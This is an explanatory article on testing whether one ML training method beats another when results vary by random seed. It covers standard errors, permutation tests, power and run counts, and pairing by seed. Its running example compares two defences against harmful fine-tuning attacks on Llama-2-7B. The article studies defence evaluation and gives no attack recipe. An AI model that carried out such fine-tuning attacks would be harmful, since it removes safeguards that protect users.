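# Testing whether one training method is more robust than another when results vary by random seed

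## Why results differ between training runs, and what a significance test does

A machine learning model is robust to the extent that it keeps working when an attacker tampers with its inputs or weights, or when it is given data unlike its training data. Researchers who propose a more robust training method usually train one model with the new method and one with an older method, then score both. But training involves random choices, and the same method gives a different score when those choices change. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to work out whether the difference in scores is larger than chance alone would produce. Statisticians have developed several tests for this.

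Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They proposed BECON, a way of training a language model before its open release so that it resists harmful fine-tuning (further training that makes a model comply with harmful requests). They compared it with RepNoise, an earlier method with the same aim, using the harmful score, which is the percentage of a model's answers to 699 malicious questions that a separate moderation model flags as harmful. Lower scores are better. After an attack of 20 epochs (passes through the attacker's data), Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 15.74 with RepNoise and 27.47 with BECON, so RepNoise was ahead by 11.7 points. They then ran both methods with more random seeds.

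| Harmful score after 20 epochs | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |

Averaged over three runs, BECON is ahead by 6.8 points. The main tables for this kind of attack include only the first seed, on which the other method is ahead.

The choice of which settings to rerun also biases the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues ran the extra seeds at two attack settings, this one and one with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁵, because RepNoise had scored lower there. A method that wins on one seed was probably a little lucky on that seed, so its lead tends to shrink on fresh seeds. Rerunning only the settings where one's own method lost therefore favours that method. The settings where BECON won still have one seed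 each. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two rerun settings as the ones where RepNoise did better, but their tables also show it ahead at 50 epochs (43.35 against 50.21 for BECON) and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ (52.36 against 54.79). In the reruns at 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise scored 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20, and BECON scored 34.33, 33.05 and 32.90. RepNoise's lead shrank from 24.7 points on the first seed to less than one point on the means.

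### What a seed changes

A run consists of training a model once with one method and then evaluating it. The random choices in a run come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the training seed is the number that starts the generator. For a model trained from scratch, the seed usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Seed noise is the variation in a score between runs of one method that differ only in their training seed.

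Differences between seeds seem to come from the combination of initial weights and data order, rather than from either alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment that used ten seeds for pretraining (the first, long training on general data) and combined the initial weights from one seed with the data order from another. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its weights did under other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other weights (0.02). The better seeds had originally scored between 0.30 and 0.41, but the best seed's weights averaged only 0.15 under other orders. This suggests that a researcher can't find good initial weights and reuse them with other data orders. Fixing the seed lets a researcher reproduce a score exactly, but that score is still only one sample of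 the results the method can produce.

Many models are trained in several stages, each with its own randomness, and how much results vary depends heavily on which stage's seed is changed. In the same work, the experimenters paired seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would have shown about a tenth of the variance. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) reports the stages separately, with three fine-tuning seeds on a single pretrained model in one table and three independent pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once, in another. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the runs in one of its tables all start from one shared model, so their spread does not measure the variation of the full pipeline.

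The RepNoise and BECON results also involve two stages, the defender's training before release and the attacker's fine-tuning after it. Nguyen and colleagues write that they "rerun both methods with three random seeds" but do not say which stage they repeated. The wording suggests the defender's training. The scores fit that reading, since RepNoise's first seed had the low score at both attack settings, as one would expect if both attacks used the same unusually resistant model. But reusing the attacker's seeds at both settings could produce the same pattern. If only the attacker's seed changed, the standard deviation of 14.84 is the spread of repeated attacks on one RepNoise model, and nobody has measured how much RepNoise itself varies from one training run to the next.

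### Robustness scores

The harmful score is one example of a robustness score, which is a run's result under attack or on shifted data. For image classifiers, the usual robustness score is robust accuracy, also called adversarial accuracy. An attack program alters each test image within a set limit, typically too small for a person to notice, and the score is the share of images the model still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy tends to overestimate the model's robustness, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Certified accuracy tends to underestimate it, because it counts only the images for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no alteration within the limit can change the model's correct answer.

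Researchers can also measure robustness without an attacker, as accuracy on a shifted test set. For example, they might train a model on scans from one group of hospitals and test it on scans from another. With or without an attacker, the score depends on a finite set of test items and on one particular trained model, so both contribute error.

### Rerunning one recipe

Before attributing a difference in scores to the training method, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary between runs of the same method. They can measure this by training with one method several times, changing only the random seed, and looking at the spread of scores.

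Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not rise, they spent several weeks building five more training corpora before they retrained one configuration of an Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with three seeds. The seed set the data order and the starting values of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that the fine-tuning adjusts. The corpus, settings, number of steps and benchmark stayed the same, and the model always output its most probable next word, so the evaluation added no randomness. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

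That range of 7.7 points was wider than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One effect still held. Training without the non-reasoning half of the corpus gave 6.9 points more on average, which is also less than 7.7, but that figure came from fifteen separately trained models rather than a single pair.

The error bar that papers usually print covers sampling error, which arises because a benchmark contains a particular 1,000 questions and another 1,000 would give a slightly different score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this error at ±3.4 points and call the variance from training "roughly twice as large". That wording is loose, but it is reasonable as a description of spread. The range of 7.7 points is 2.3 times 3.4. If 3.4 is a 95% margin, the matching margin for a single training run is 1.96 times their standard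 deviation of 4.4, or 8.6 points, which is 2.5 times as large. The difference is far greater for RepNoise, whose highest and lowest runs are 28.6 points apart, while its sampling error is about ±3.5 points with 699 questions and a score near 32.

That study measured accuracy on an ordinary benchmark with one model family, so the 7.7 points do not transfer to robustness scores. They do not even transfer to other measurements of the same three runs, where the typical length of the model's reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. Two runs had similar accuracy and the third did much worse, failing to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. RepNoise also had one run far below the other two. Neither set of runs looks much like the bell curve that many tests assume, although three points are too few to establish the shape of a distribution.

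Other studies have also found large differences between runs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten runs of one recipe for RoBERTa, an older language model, with the data splits and evaluation held fixed. Accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139, and on another dataset one run identified no positive examples correctly. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, one model's gain on one dataset was −0.060 with a single seed and +0.059 ± 0.075 over five. The sign reversed with more runs, as it did for RepNoise and BECON.

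### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial for researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), treats a method's score as a random quantity and each run as one draw of it. The method's true mean is the average score it would have over infinitely many runs, and the average of the completed runs estimates it. The true gap between two methods is the difference between their true means. The observed gap, here 6.8 points, is the difference between their averages and estimates the true gap.

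The standard deviation across runs is the typical distance of one run from its method's mean. For n runs with scores xᵢ and average x̄ the usual estimate is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

RepNoise's three runs lie 16.6 below, 12.0 above and 4.6 above their average. The squares of the unrounded distances add up to 440.7. Dividing by n − 1, which is 2, gives 220.3, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 14.84. The divisor is n − 1 because the average comes from the same runs, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean, and dividing by n would tend to underestimate the spread.

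The standard error of a mean is the typical error of the average, and it equals the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of runs. It shrinks as runs are added, whereas the standard deviation settles at the method's real variability. RepNoise's standard error is 14.84/√3, or 8.6, and BECON's is 1.0. The standard error of the gap between them is √(8.6² + 1.0²), which is also 8.6, so the observed gap of 6.8 points is smaller than its typical error. Papers report either the standard deviation or the standard error after a ± sign, sometimes without saying which, and with three runs the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error.

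With only three runs, the average depends heavily on each one. BECON's lead is 16.0 points without the first seed, 0.3 without the second and 4.0 without the third. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average when there are many runs, but 4.3 when there are three, because the standard error is then itself a rough estimate. For RepNoise, the interval runs from −4.5 to 69.2, which includes impossible scores.

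The standard deviation is even less certain. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval from three runs stretches from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 for their own 4.4 points, so their multiple of "roughly twice" is very uncertain too. The same calculation gives 7.7 to 93 for RepNoise's 14.84 and 0.9 to 10.5 for BECON's 1.66. Those two ranges barely overlap, so the claim that RepNoise is the less stable method is better supported than any claim about which has the lower mean.

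Small samples also tend to underestimate how much results vary. Colas and colleagues simulated draws from a bell curve and found that the standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and often much further off. For three runs, the same theory gives an average shortfall of 11%, and the estimate is less than half the true value about one time in five. So even if three seeds give similar results, the method may still vary widely across seeds.

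### What a significance test does

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, normally that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of observing a gap at least as far from zero as the measured one if the null hypothesis were true.

The six runs at 20 epochs are few enough to work one out by counting. Suppose that the choice between RepNoise and BECON made no difference at all. Then the six scores are six draws from one pool, and any three of them could just as easily have carried the name RepNoise. There are 20 ways to pick three runs out of six. In 8 of the 20, the two groups differ by at least 6.8 points in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 8/20, or 0.4. A gap of this size would turn up two times in five between identical methods. (This shuffling procedure, a permutation test, takes a slightly stronger null hypothesis than equal means, because it supposes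 that the two methods have the same spread as well, which looks doubtful here.)

A p-value of 0.4 means only that these results would be unsurprising if the methods did not differ. The results would also be unsurprising under many nonzero true gaps, so the p-value is not evidence that the methods are equal. It also does not mean there is a 40% chance that they are.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value falls below 0.05. The false positive rate is how often a test finds a significant difference when the true gap is zero. If the test's assumptions hold, the 0.05 threshold keeps this rate to one in twenty. Colas and colleagues produced a false positive by comparing two sets of five runs of the same reinforcement learning program, as if they were two different algorithms. Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, gave a p-value of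 0.031. If one set had been labelled as a new algorithm, a researcher could have published the difference as an improvement.

A test's power is how often it detects a true gap of a given size. The permutation test above has no power at the 0.05 threshold, because even if all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, 2 of the 20 arrangements are that extreme and the p-value is 0.1. Welch's t-test can get below 0.05 with three runs per method, but it does so by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. In another example from Colas and colleagues, two variants of an algorithm had average scores of 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each. They calculated that if the true gap were as large as the observed one, a test with five runs per variant would detect it 49% of the time.

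Power depends on the relative effect size, which is the true gap divided by the pooled standard deviation across runs. (Colas and colleagues use "effect size" for the gap in its original units.) With equal numbers of runs, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. For RepNoise and BECON it is 10.6, which describes neither method's spread well, and the estimated relative effect size is 6.8/10.6, or 0.64. In the reinforcement learning example with 49% power, the relative effect size is about 1.2. Halving the relative effect size roughly quadruples the number of runs needed for the same power.

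## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as one observation

Nguyen and colleagues report three harmful scores for each method. These are three observations if each score comes from a different defended model, but only one if they come from repeated attacks on the same model. To avoid this ambiguity, a researcher has to decide before training which new cases the result should hold for, then repeat whatever would differ in those cases.

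| The result should hold for | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training seeds, with the same test set and attack | Complete training runs |
| New test items from the same source | Runs and test items |
| New shifts, such as scans from other hospitals | Runs and shifts |
| New attempts by the attacker | Runs and attacks on each trained model |
| New hyperparameter searches | The whole search, including the choice of the winning settings |

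Repeating one of these does not make up for failing to repeat another. A hundred runs tested on scans from a single hospital would estimate the gap at that hospital precisely, but would not show how much the gap varies between hospitals. Likewise, a hundred runs with one set of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher chooses before training) would not show how much the result depends on luck in finding those settings.

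### Two trained models or two training methods

On the first seed, RepNoise led by 11.7 points. With the 699 questions as the observations, that lead is more than five times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so this RepNoise model was almost certainly safer than this BECON model after this attack. But after two more seeds, BECON was ahead on average. A comparison of two training methods therefore has to count each run as one observation, although questions are the right observations for comparing two trained models.

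In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analyses comparisons between trained models by splitting the variance of a model's score into data variance, which arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. This is not reliable evidence that the second is better, even if each model always answers a given question the same way, because a different set of 100 questions would typically shift either total by about 5. Rerunning the models or retraining them with other seeds would never reveal this variation if the 100 questions stayed the same.

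Wang addresses much of the noise by comparing the models question by question, since similar models tend to fail on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance if the test ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

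These gains make the comparison of two particular models more precise, but they don't account for how the results would change if someone trained the models again. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated two methods with the same true mean and a standard deviation between runs of one point on a 100-point scale. They built 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test items while keeping the trained models fixed. Those intervals contained the true gap of zero only about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because it also made the intervals narrower.

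### Seed variance and item variance

Knopov and Shvai describe a run's score with a two-level model. Each run has a true score, which it would get on endless test items. That true score differs from the method's mean because of the training seed, and the measured score differs from the true score because the test set is finite. If every run gets its own fresh sample of test items, the two variances add up:

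variance of a run's score = σ² + v

Here σ² is the seed variance and v is the item variance. With n runs of each method, the observed gap between methods A and B has

variance of the gap = (σ_A² + v_A)/n + (σ_B² + v_B)/n.

The square root of that is the standard error of the gap. When the score is a percentage of items, the item variance v is the binomial variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the score as a proportion and m is the number of items. A test set ten times larger therefore cuts v to a tenth and leaves σ² unchanged, while more runs shrink the contributions of both. Knopov and Shvai also show that the ordinary variance between runs estimates the sum σ² + v, so there is no need to measure the two parts separately.

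For RepNoise, the binomial variance is little more than 1% of the observed variance between runs. For BECON, the binomial standard deviation is 1.65 points and the observed one is 1.66. If each BECON run had been tested on different questions, item variance alone would account for nearly all the variation among the three runs. But the runs were tested on the same questions, so item variance and seed variance don't simply add up to the observed variance.

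### One test set for every run

Almost all published comparisons score every run on the same test items. Knopov and Shvai treat this as a separate case, in which the variance between runs can be smaller than the binomial variance.

Their main example is SST-2, a task in which a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They fine-tuned 25 copies of the language model BERT on this task, which other researchers had pretrained from different seeds. Average accuracy on 872 test sentences was 92.0%, for which the binomial standard deviation is 0.92 points. The standard deviation across the 25 runs was only 0.49 points, because all 25 runs classified the same 82% of the sentences correctly, and those sentences add nothing to the differences between runs. The binomial formula would be right if each run were tested on new sentences, some easier and some harder.

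Their figures also allow a rough check on how much the SST-2 runs differ in overall quality. Whether one run gets a sentence right correlates at 0.70 with whether another run does, which leaves about 30% of the binomial variance once the sentences are fixed. That gives a standard deviation of 0.50 points, almost exactly the observed value, so the runs differ by about as much as they would if a few hard sentences switched between right and wrong independently from run to run. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence implies another, the same calculation gives 2.3 points but the observed standard deviation is 6.1, so some of those runs really are much better than others.

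This affects how many runs a study needs. Knopov and Shvai calculate that 5 runs per method are enough to show, with 80% power, that two equally good methods differ by less than one point on SST-2. A researcher who added the binomial variance to the variance between runs would plan for 20.

The saving limits the conclusion to those 872 sentences. If one method suits them better than it suits film reviews in general, that advantage appears in every run, so more runs do not reduce the error and the spread between runs does not show it. When the test items are a random sample from a larger population, the researcher can estimate the error by resampling the items, as the two-level bootstrap does along with the runs. Resampling can't correct for the choice of population, so the researcher needs several test sets for that.

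The reasoning also assumes that the test set played no part in training. Saving a model at many points during training and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test images breaks this assumption. Knopov and Shvai raise the same worry about their own data, because people often use the SST-2 sentences to choose when to stop fine-tuning, and the release does not document whether that happened.

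### Several sources of variance at once

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured four sources of variance in a small reinforcement learning task, in which an agent in a grid world had to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps while seeing only the cells in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM, a network that can carry information from one step to the next, and an MLP, which has no memory, on the same 30 seeds. Each trained agent played 64 test maps, then replayed them three times with the same weights but fresh random numbers for choosing actions, so any change in outcome had to come from the evaluation. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of the test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%.

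For the MLP, the variances came out as follows, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

| Source | Variance for one episode | Contribution to a run's score over 64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed × map (a seed does unusually well on some maps) | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |
| Map (some maps are harder for every run) | 0.0911 | 0.0014, for claims about new maps only |

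Evaluation noise is by far the largest source of variance in a single episode, but averaging over 64 maps reduces it below the seed variance. Map difficulty doesn't matter when both methods play the same maps and the claim is about those maps.

To plan a comparison paired by seed, Reveron-Fonseca calculates the same components for the difference between the two methods on each seed. The variance of one seed's difference is

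V = V_seed + V_seed×map / M + V_noise / (M × R),

with M maps and R evaluations of each trained model. The number of paired seeds needed to detect a true gap δ is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to a p-value threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. Because it relies on the bell curve, the formula underestimates the number of runs needed when its result is only a handful. Here the evaluation noise in the difference is 0.2111 per episode, or 0.0033 over 64 maps. This is a quarter of V, so V is about 0.0132, and detecting a gap of 10 points requires 7.85 × 0.0132 / 0.01 = 10.4, or 11 seeds. A gap of 5 points requires 43. Evaluating each model three times instead of once lowers that only to 36, because most of V is real variation between seeds.

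Results differ for other scores from the same runs. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold twice in a row during training. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this result, and replaying the saved models changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation each, or 46 seeds with three evaluations each. Scores that label each run robust or not robust are likely to have the same problem when many runs are near the threshold.

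For claims about new maps, the number of maps becomes the main limit on precision. A 95% interval of ±5 points around the gap takes 21 seeds on the fixed maps and 178 if it has to cover new ones. A robustness study with only a few shifts has a similar problem, and compensating for it takes many more seeds.

The LSTM was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, but this did not show why it did better. When Reveron-Fonseca gave an MLP of the same size the number of steps elapsed, the MLP came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. Repeated runs support a claim about two complete training recipes, not about which part of a recipe caused the difference. If a new robust training method also uses a larger model or extra data, the researcher needs further runs that change one part at a time.

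### Repeated attacks and shared starting points

Attacks also involve randomness. A program that searches for damaging changes to an image may start from a random point, and an attacker who fine-tunes a language model has a training seed too. This randomness replaces evaluation noise in Reveron-Fonseca's formula. If each trained model faces R attacks and its score is their average, the variance of a run's score, with the test items fixed, is the seed variance plus the attack variance divided by R. Extra attacks reduce only the second term, and measuring the attack variance requires attacking at least some models more than once. For RepNoise, two or three attacks on each of several separately trained models would show whether the standard deviation of 14.84 comes from the defence or from the attacker.

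Instead of averaging, a researcher may prefer to score each model by its worst result over R attacks, because an attacker who can try several times will keep the most damaging result. If each method's three published scores came from three attacks on one model, the worst results would be 44.35 for RepNoise and 27.47 for BECON, a gap of 16.9 points instead of 6.8. More attacks can make the worst result worse but never better, so R has to be the same for both methods and fixed in advance.

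Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times raises the same issue. The BERT collection contains 125 models, made by fine-tuning 25 pretrained models with five seeds each. Knopov and Shvai found that the pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on SST-2. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the mean of the 125 models is then about as precise as the mean of 125 / (1 + 4 × 0.38) ≈ 50 independent models. The pretraining seed's share was 13% on RTE and 89.9% in the experiment described earlier, which used seven pretraining seeds. Because the share varies so much, researchers should measure their own. Knopov and Shvai conclude that a run has to include every random stage that the compared methods rerun. If both methods change only the fine-tuning, researchers can reuse one pretrained model, but the result then applies only to that model.

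### When the data split matters more than the seed

In some studies, changing the seed also changes how the data are split into training and test sets. Fuchs and Kreiss (2026), in *Beyond Differences*, compared methods that predict how much a treatment, such as a marketing email, raises a person's chance of responding. On real datasets, each of their 30 seeds assigned a random 80% of the data to the training pool and the rest to the test set. Two such test sets share about a fifth of their members, and the training sets overlap even more. The 30 differences between two methods are therefore correlated, so an ordinary t-test, which divides their variance by 30, underestimates the uncertainty in the mean difference.

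They use the corrected resampled t-test, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003. If any two of the J differences have correlation ρ, the variance of their average does not fall to zero as J grows. The variance that the researcher measures between the differences, s², is also too small, because it leaves out what they have in common. Correcting for both gives

variance of the average difference = s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

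When Fuchs and Kreiss trained on the full 80%, they set ρ/(1 − ρ) to 0.25, the ratio of test to training data. With 30 seeds, the bracket is 0.283 instead of 0.033, so the standard error is 2.9 times as large as in the ordinary test. The standard error could not fall below half of s, however many seeds they ran. On simulated data, where every seed drew a completely new sample, they set ρ to zero and used the ordinary paired test.

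They also estimated how much of the variation came from the choice of test set, by resampling the test set 200 times while leaving the predictions unchanged. The median share was 88% for their ranking score and 70% for their calibration error, so a bigger test set would help them more than additional seeds.

The number of different splits can also be smaller than the number of seeds. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict the result of an action in planning problems. In its package delivery domain, the correct result was among the network's top five guesses 99.9% of the time on new steps from problems seen in training, with a standard error of 0.0 over three seeds. On unseen problems, the figure was 53.7%, with a standard error of 9.8. Scores near 100 have little room to vary, which explains part of the difference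 in standard errors. But the test on unseen problems uses only one or two problems per domain, and in the paper's comparison with other methods, two of the three seeds share the same test problems. The standard error therefore assumes three independent observations when the seeds include only two different selections of test problems.

In other experiments, the seed matters more. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed and were tested on the same 10,000 images. The binomial variance was 14% of the variance between runs, so testing on more images would have reduced that variance only slightly.

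### Pairing by seed

A comparison is paired by seed when each run of one method has a partner from the other method with the same seed or starting point, and the test uses the differences within pairs. The variance of one such difference is

s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B,

where r is the correlation between partners. Pairing helps if r is clearly positive, because whatever makes one run good or bad then tends to affect its partner too. If r is near zero, pairing brings no benefit and has a small cost, since n pairs give a less certain estimate of the variance than 2n separate runs.

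Using the same seed number doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. In the BERT collection, paired runs that differed only in their fine-tuning learning rate started from the same pretrained model, and their accuracies on SST-2 correlated at 0.48. Among the small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai compared two optimisers (the rules that update the weights) and two activation functions, using ten pairs of runs for each comparison. The correlations were −0.23 for the optimisers and −0.44 for the activation functions, both indistinguishable from zero with ten pairs. If these were the true correlations, a new paired study of the optimisers would need 36 runs in total to match the power of 28 unpaired runs, and one of the activation functions would need 28 to match 20.

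A common seed gave Reveron-Fonseca's two agents the same order of training maps, but it could not give them the same initial network because they had different numbers of weights, 11,367 and 2,919. The standard deviations across seeds were 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, so the difference between independent runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The value of V above corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.5, so pairing by seed reduced the variation very little.

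RepNoise and BECON have only three runs each. If the columns of their table are pairs, the differences are −11.7, 19.7 and 12.3 points, with a standard deviation of 16.5. Pairing then raises the standard error of the gap from 8.6 to 9.5, because the seed with RepNoise's best score has BECON's worst. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but there is also no obvious reason to expect a positive one. Both methods started from the same Llama-2-7B on every seed, so the starting point can't make one pair differ from the next.

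Researchers should therefore decide whether to pair runs based on what the paired runs share, such as initial weights, a pretrained model or a data split, and they should decide before seeing the scores. Deciding afterwards lets them pick the more favourable result. For the learning rates on SST-2, Knopov and Shvai's test of whether the gap is under one point gave a p-value of 0.125 without pairing and 0.059 with it.

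### Writing the claim down

A new comparison of RepNoise and BECON could keep the same attack and questions, but the result would then apply only to that attack and those 699 questions. Each observation should be a complete training run of a defence, with several attacks on each defended model so that one unlucky attack isn't mistaken for a bad defence. There is no clear reason to pair RepNoise runs with BECON runs.

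The margin is the largest gap that the researcher treats as too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai set it by asking what difference would change a practical decision, such as whether a small gain justifies a more complicated method. For the harmful score, 5 points would mean about 35 more harmful answers out of 699, and a developer might reasonably ignore anything smaller. With that margin, the claim could read:

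Across new training runs that start from the released Llama-2-7B, BECON has a lower mean harmful score than RepNoise on these 699 questions after a 20-epoch fine-tuning attack. One observation is one complete defence training run, scored by its average harmful score over three attacks with different attacker seeds. The two methods' runs are independent and not paired by seed. A gap of less than 5 points is too small to matter.

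## How many training runs are needed

A test of whether BECON is more robust than RepNoise will probably miss a real advantage if each defence is trained too few times. A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to make detection likely. Its inputs are the smallest gap the researcher wants to detect, each method's standard deviation across runs, the false positive rate and the desired power.

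### Deriving the run count

Suppose that the true gap between two methods is δ, that each method gets n independent runs, and that the standard deviations across runs are s_A and s_B. If someone repeated the whole comparison many times, the observed gaps would form a bell curve around δ with

standard error = √((s_A² + s_B²) / n).

With a false positive rate of 0.05, the test declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because only 5% of a bell curve centred on zero lies further out than that. For a power of 80%, the observed gap has to pass this threshold in 80% of the repetitions. In any bell curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so that point has to sit on the threshold. The centre, δ, is then 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives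 the number of runs for each method:

n = (z_α + z_power)² × (s_A² + s_B²) / δ²

Here z_α is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. Reveron-Fonseca's formula for paired seeds is the same, except that it uses the variance of the paired differences instead of the sum of the two variances. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01 raises the first factor to 11.7, which requires about 50% more runs. Raising the power to 90% instead raises it to 10.5, which requires about a third more.

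The gap is squared because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Detecting a gap half as large requires a standard error half as large, which takes four times as many runs.

For RepNoise and BECON after 20 epochs, the variances are 220.3 and 2.8, which add up to 223.1. The observed gap is 6.78 points before rounding, and its square is 46.0. The formula gives 7.85 × 223.1 / 46.0 = 38.1, so each method needs 39 runs, or 78 in total. If the true gap were half as large, each method would need 153 runs.

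### Which gap to plan for

The figure of 39 assumes that the true gap equals the gap seen in three runs. If the true gap were 3.4 points, a comparison with 39 runs of each method would detect it only about 29% of the time. The observed gap is also a poor basis for planning because chance can make it tiny. At the other attack setting that Nguyen and colleagues reran, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the means differ by 0.7 points, and the formula gives about 5,700 runs of each method.

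It is better to plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice, because it doesn't depend on any results, while published gaps tend to be too large when the studies behind them had low power. With the 5-point margin for the harmful score, the formula gives about 70 runs per method at 20 epochs and about 127 at the lower learning rate. The second number is higher only because RepNoise's scores varied more at that setting.

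Someone with a fixed budget can turn the formula round and calculate the smallest gap that n runs would detect with 80% power:

δ = 2.8 × √((s_A² + s_B²) / n)

With ten runs each of RepNoise and BECON, a researcher could detect a gap of about 13 points. With three runs each, the formula gives 24 points, and the real figure is larger because the formula treats the standard deviations as known. A researcher can therefore tell before training that a small study would be unlikely to detect a 5-point difference.

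### Giving the noisier method more runs

Equal numbers of runs are wasteful here, since RepNoise accounts for 99% of the combined variance and extra BECON runs barely change the standard error. With n_A and n_B runs, the variance of the gap is s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B. One more run of A lowers it by about s_A²/n_A², and one fewer run of B raises it by about s_B²/n_B². For a fixed total, the best split makes these two changes equal, which means that the numbers of runs are in proportion to the standard deviations. The run count for method A is then

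n_A = 7.85 × s_A × (s_A + s_B) / δ²

and swapping the letters gives the count for B. For the 6.8-point gap, this comes to 42 runs of RepNoise and 5 of BECON, a total of 47 instead of 78. The saving depends on how much the standard deviations differ. If one were only twice the other, the best split would save 10%. When runs of the two methods cost different amounts, the best numbers are in proportion to each standard deviation divided by the square root of the cost of a run.

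Using only five BECON runs would be risky, because that number relies on a standard deviation estimated from three runs. The 95% interval for that standard deviation extends up to 10.5 points. If the true standard deviation were that high, a comparison of 42 RepNoise runs with 5 BECON runs would detect the 6.8-point gap at most a quarter of the time. Using 40 RepNoise runs and 10 BECON runs gives the same planned power and requires only three more runs in total.

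### The standard deviation that goes into the formula

RepNoise's standard deviation is even less certain, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 93 points. At the lower end, detecting the 6.8-point gap would take 11 runs of each method. The upper end is impossible because scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, but even 50 would require about 430 runs of each method. The estimate of 39 runs could therefore be too high by a factor of more than three or too low by a factor of about ten.

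Researchers with no runs of their own can badly misjudge how many they need if they borrow a standard deviation from another benchmark. In Knopov and Shvai's results for the BERT models, the same pretrained models and fine-tuning recipe gave a standard deviation across runs of 0.21 points on MNLI (a larger test of whether one sentence implies another), 0.49 on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE. For a 1-point gap between two methods that vary this much, the formula gives 1, 4 and about 580 runs of each method.

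In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the formula to language models whose scores had a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Verma notes that many published gains are about 2 points and that almost nobody does a hundred training runs to confirm one.

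The book also lists quantities that people mistakenly put into the formula, including the change in a model's score between saved versions during training and the sampling error of the test set. Neither measures how much scores vary between training runs. With 699 questions, the sampling error is about 1.8 points for RepNoise and 1.6 for BECON, and putting those values into the formula gives a single run of each method, which is far too few.

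The other way to gain power is to reduce the standard deviation. The number of runs needed scales with its square, so cutting the standard deviation to a third cuts the run count to about a ninth. In one of Verma's comparisons, models in a compressed 4-bit number format varied about a third as much between seeds as models in a 16-bit format, which lowered the run count from 56 to about 7. The smaller run count is enough only for claims about the compressed models, because the number format is part of the recipe.

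Averaging several attacks on each trained model reduces only the variation that comes from the attacker's seed. If all of RepNoise's variation came from that seed, three attacks per model would lower the number of training runs needed from 39 per method to 13. If it all came from the defence's training, each method would still need 39.

### Run counts in deep reinforcement learning

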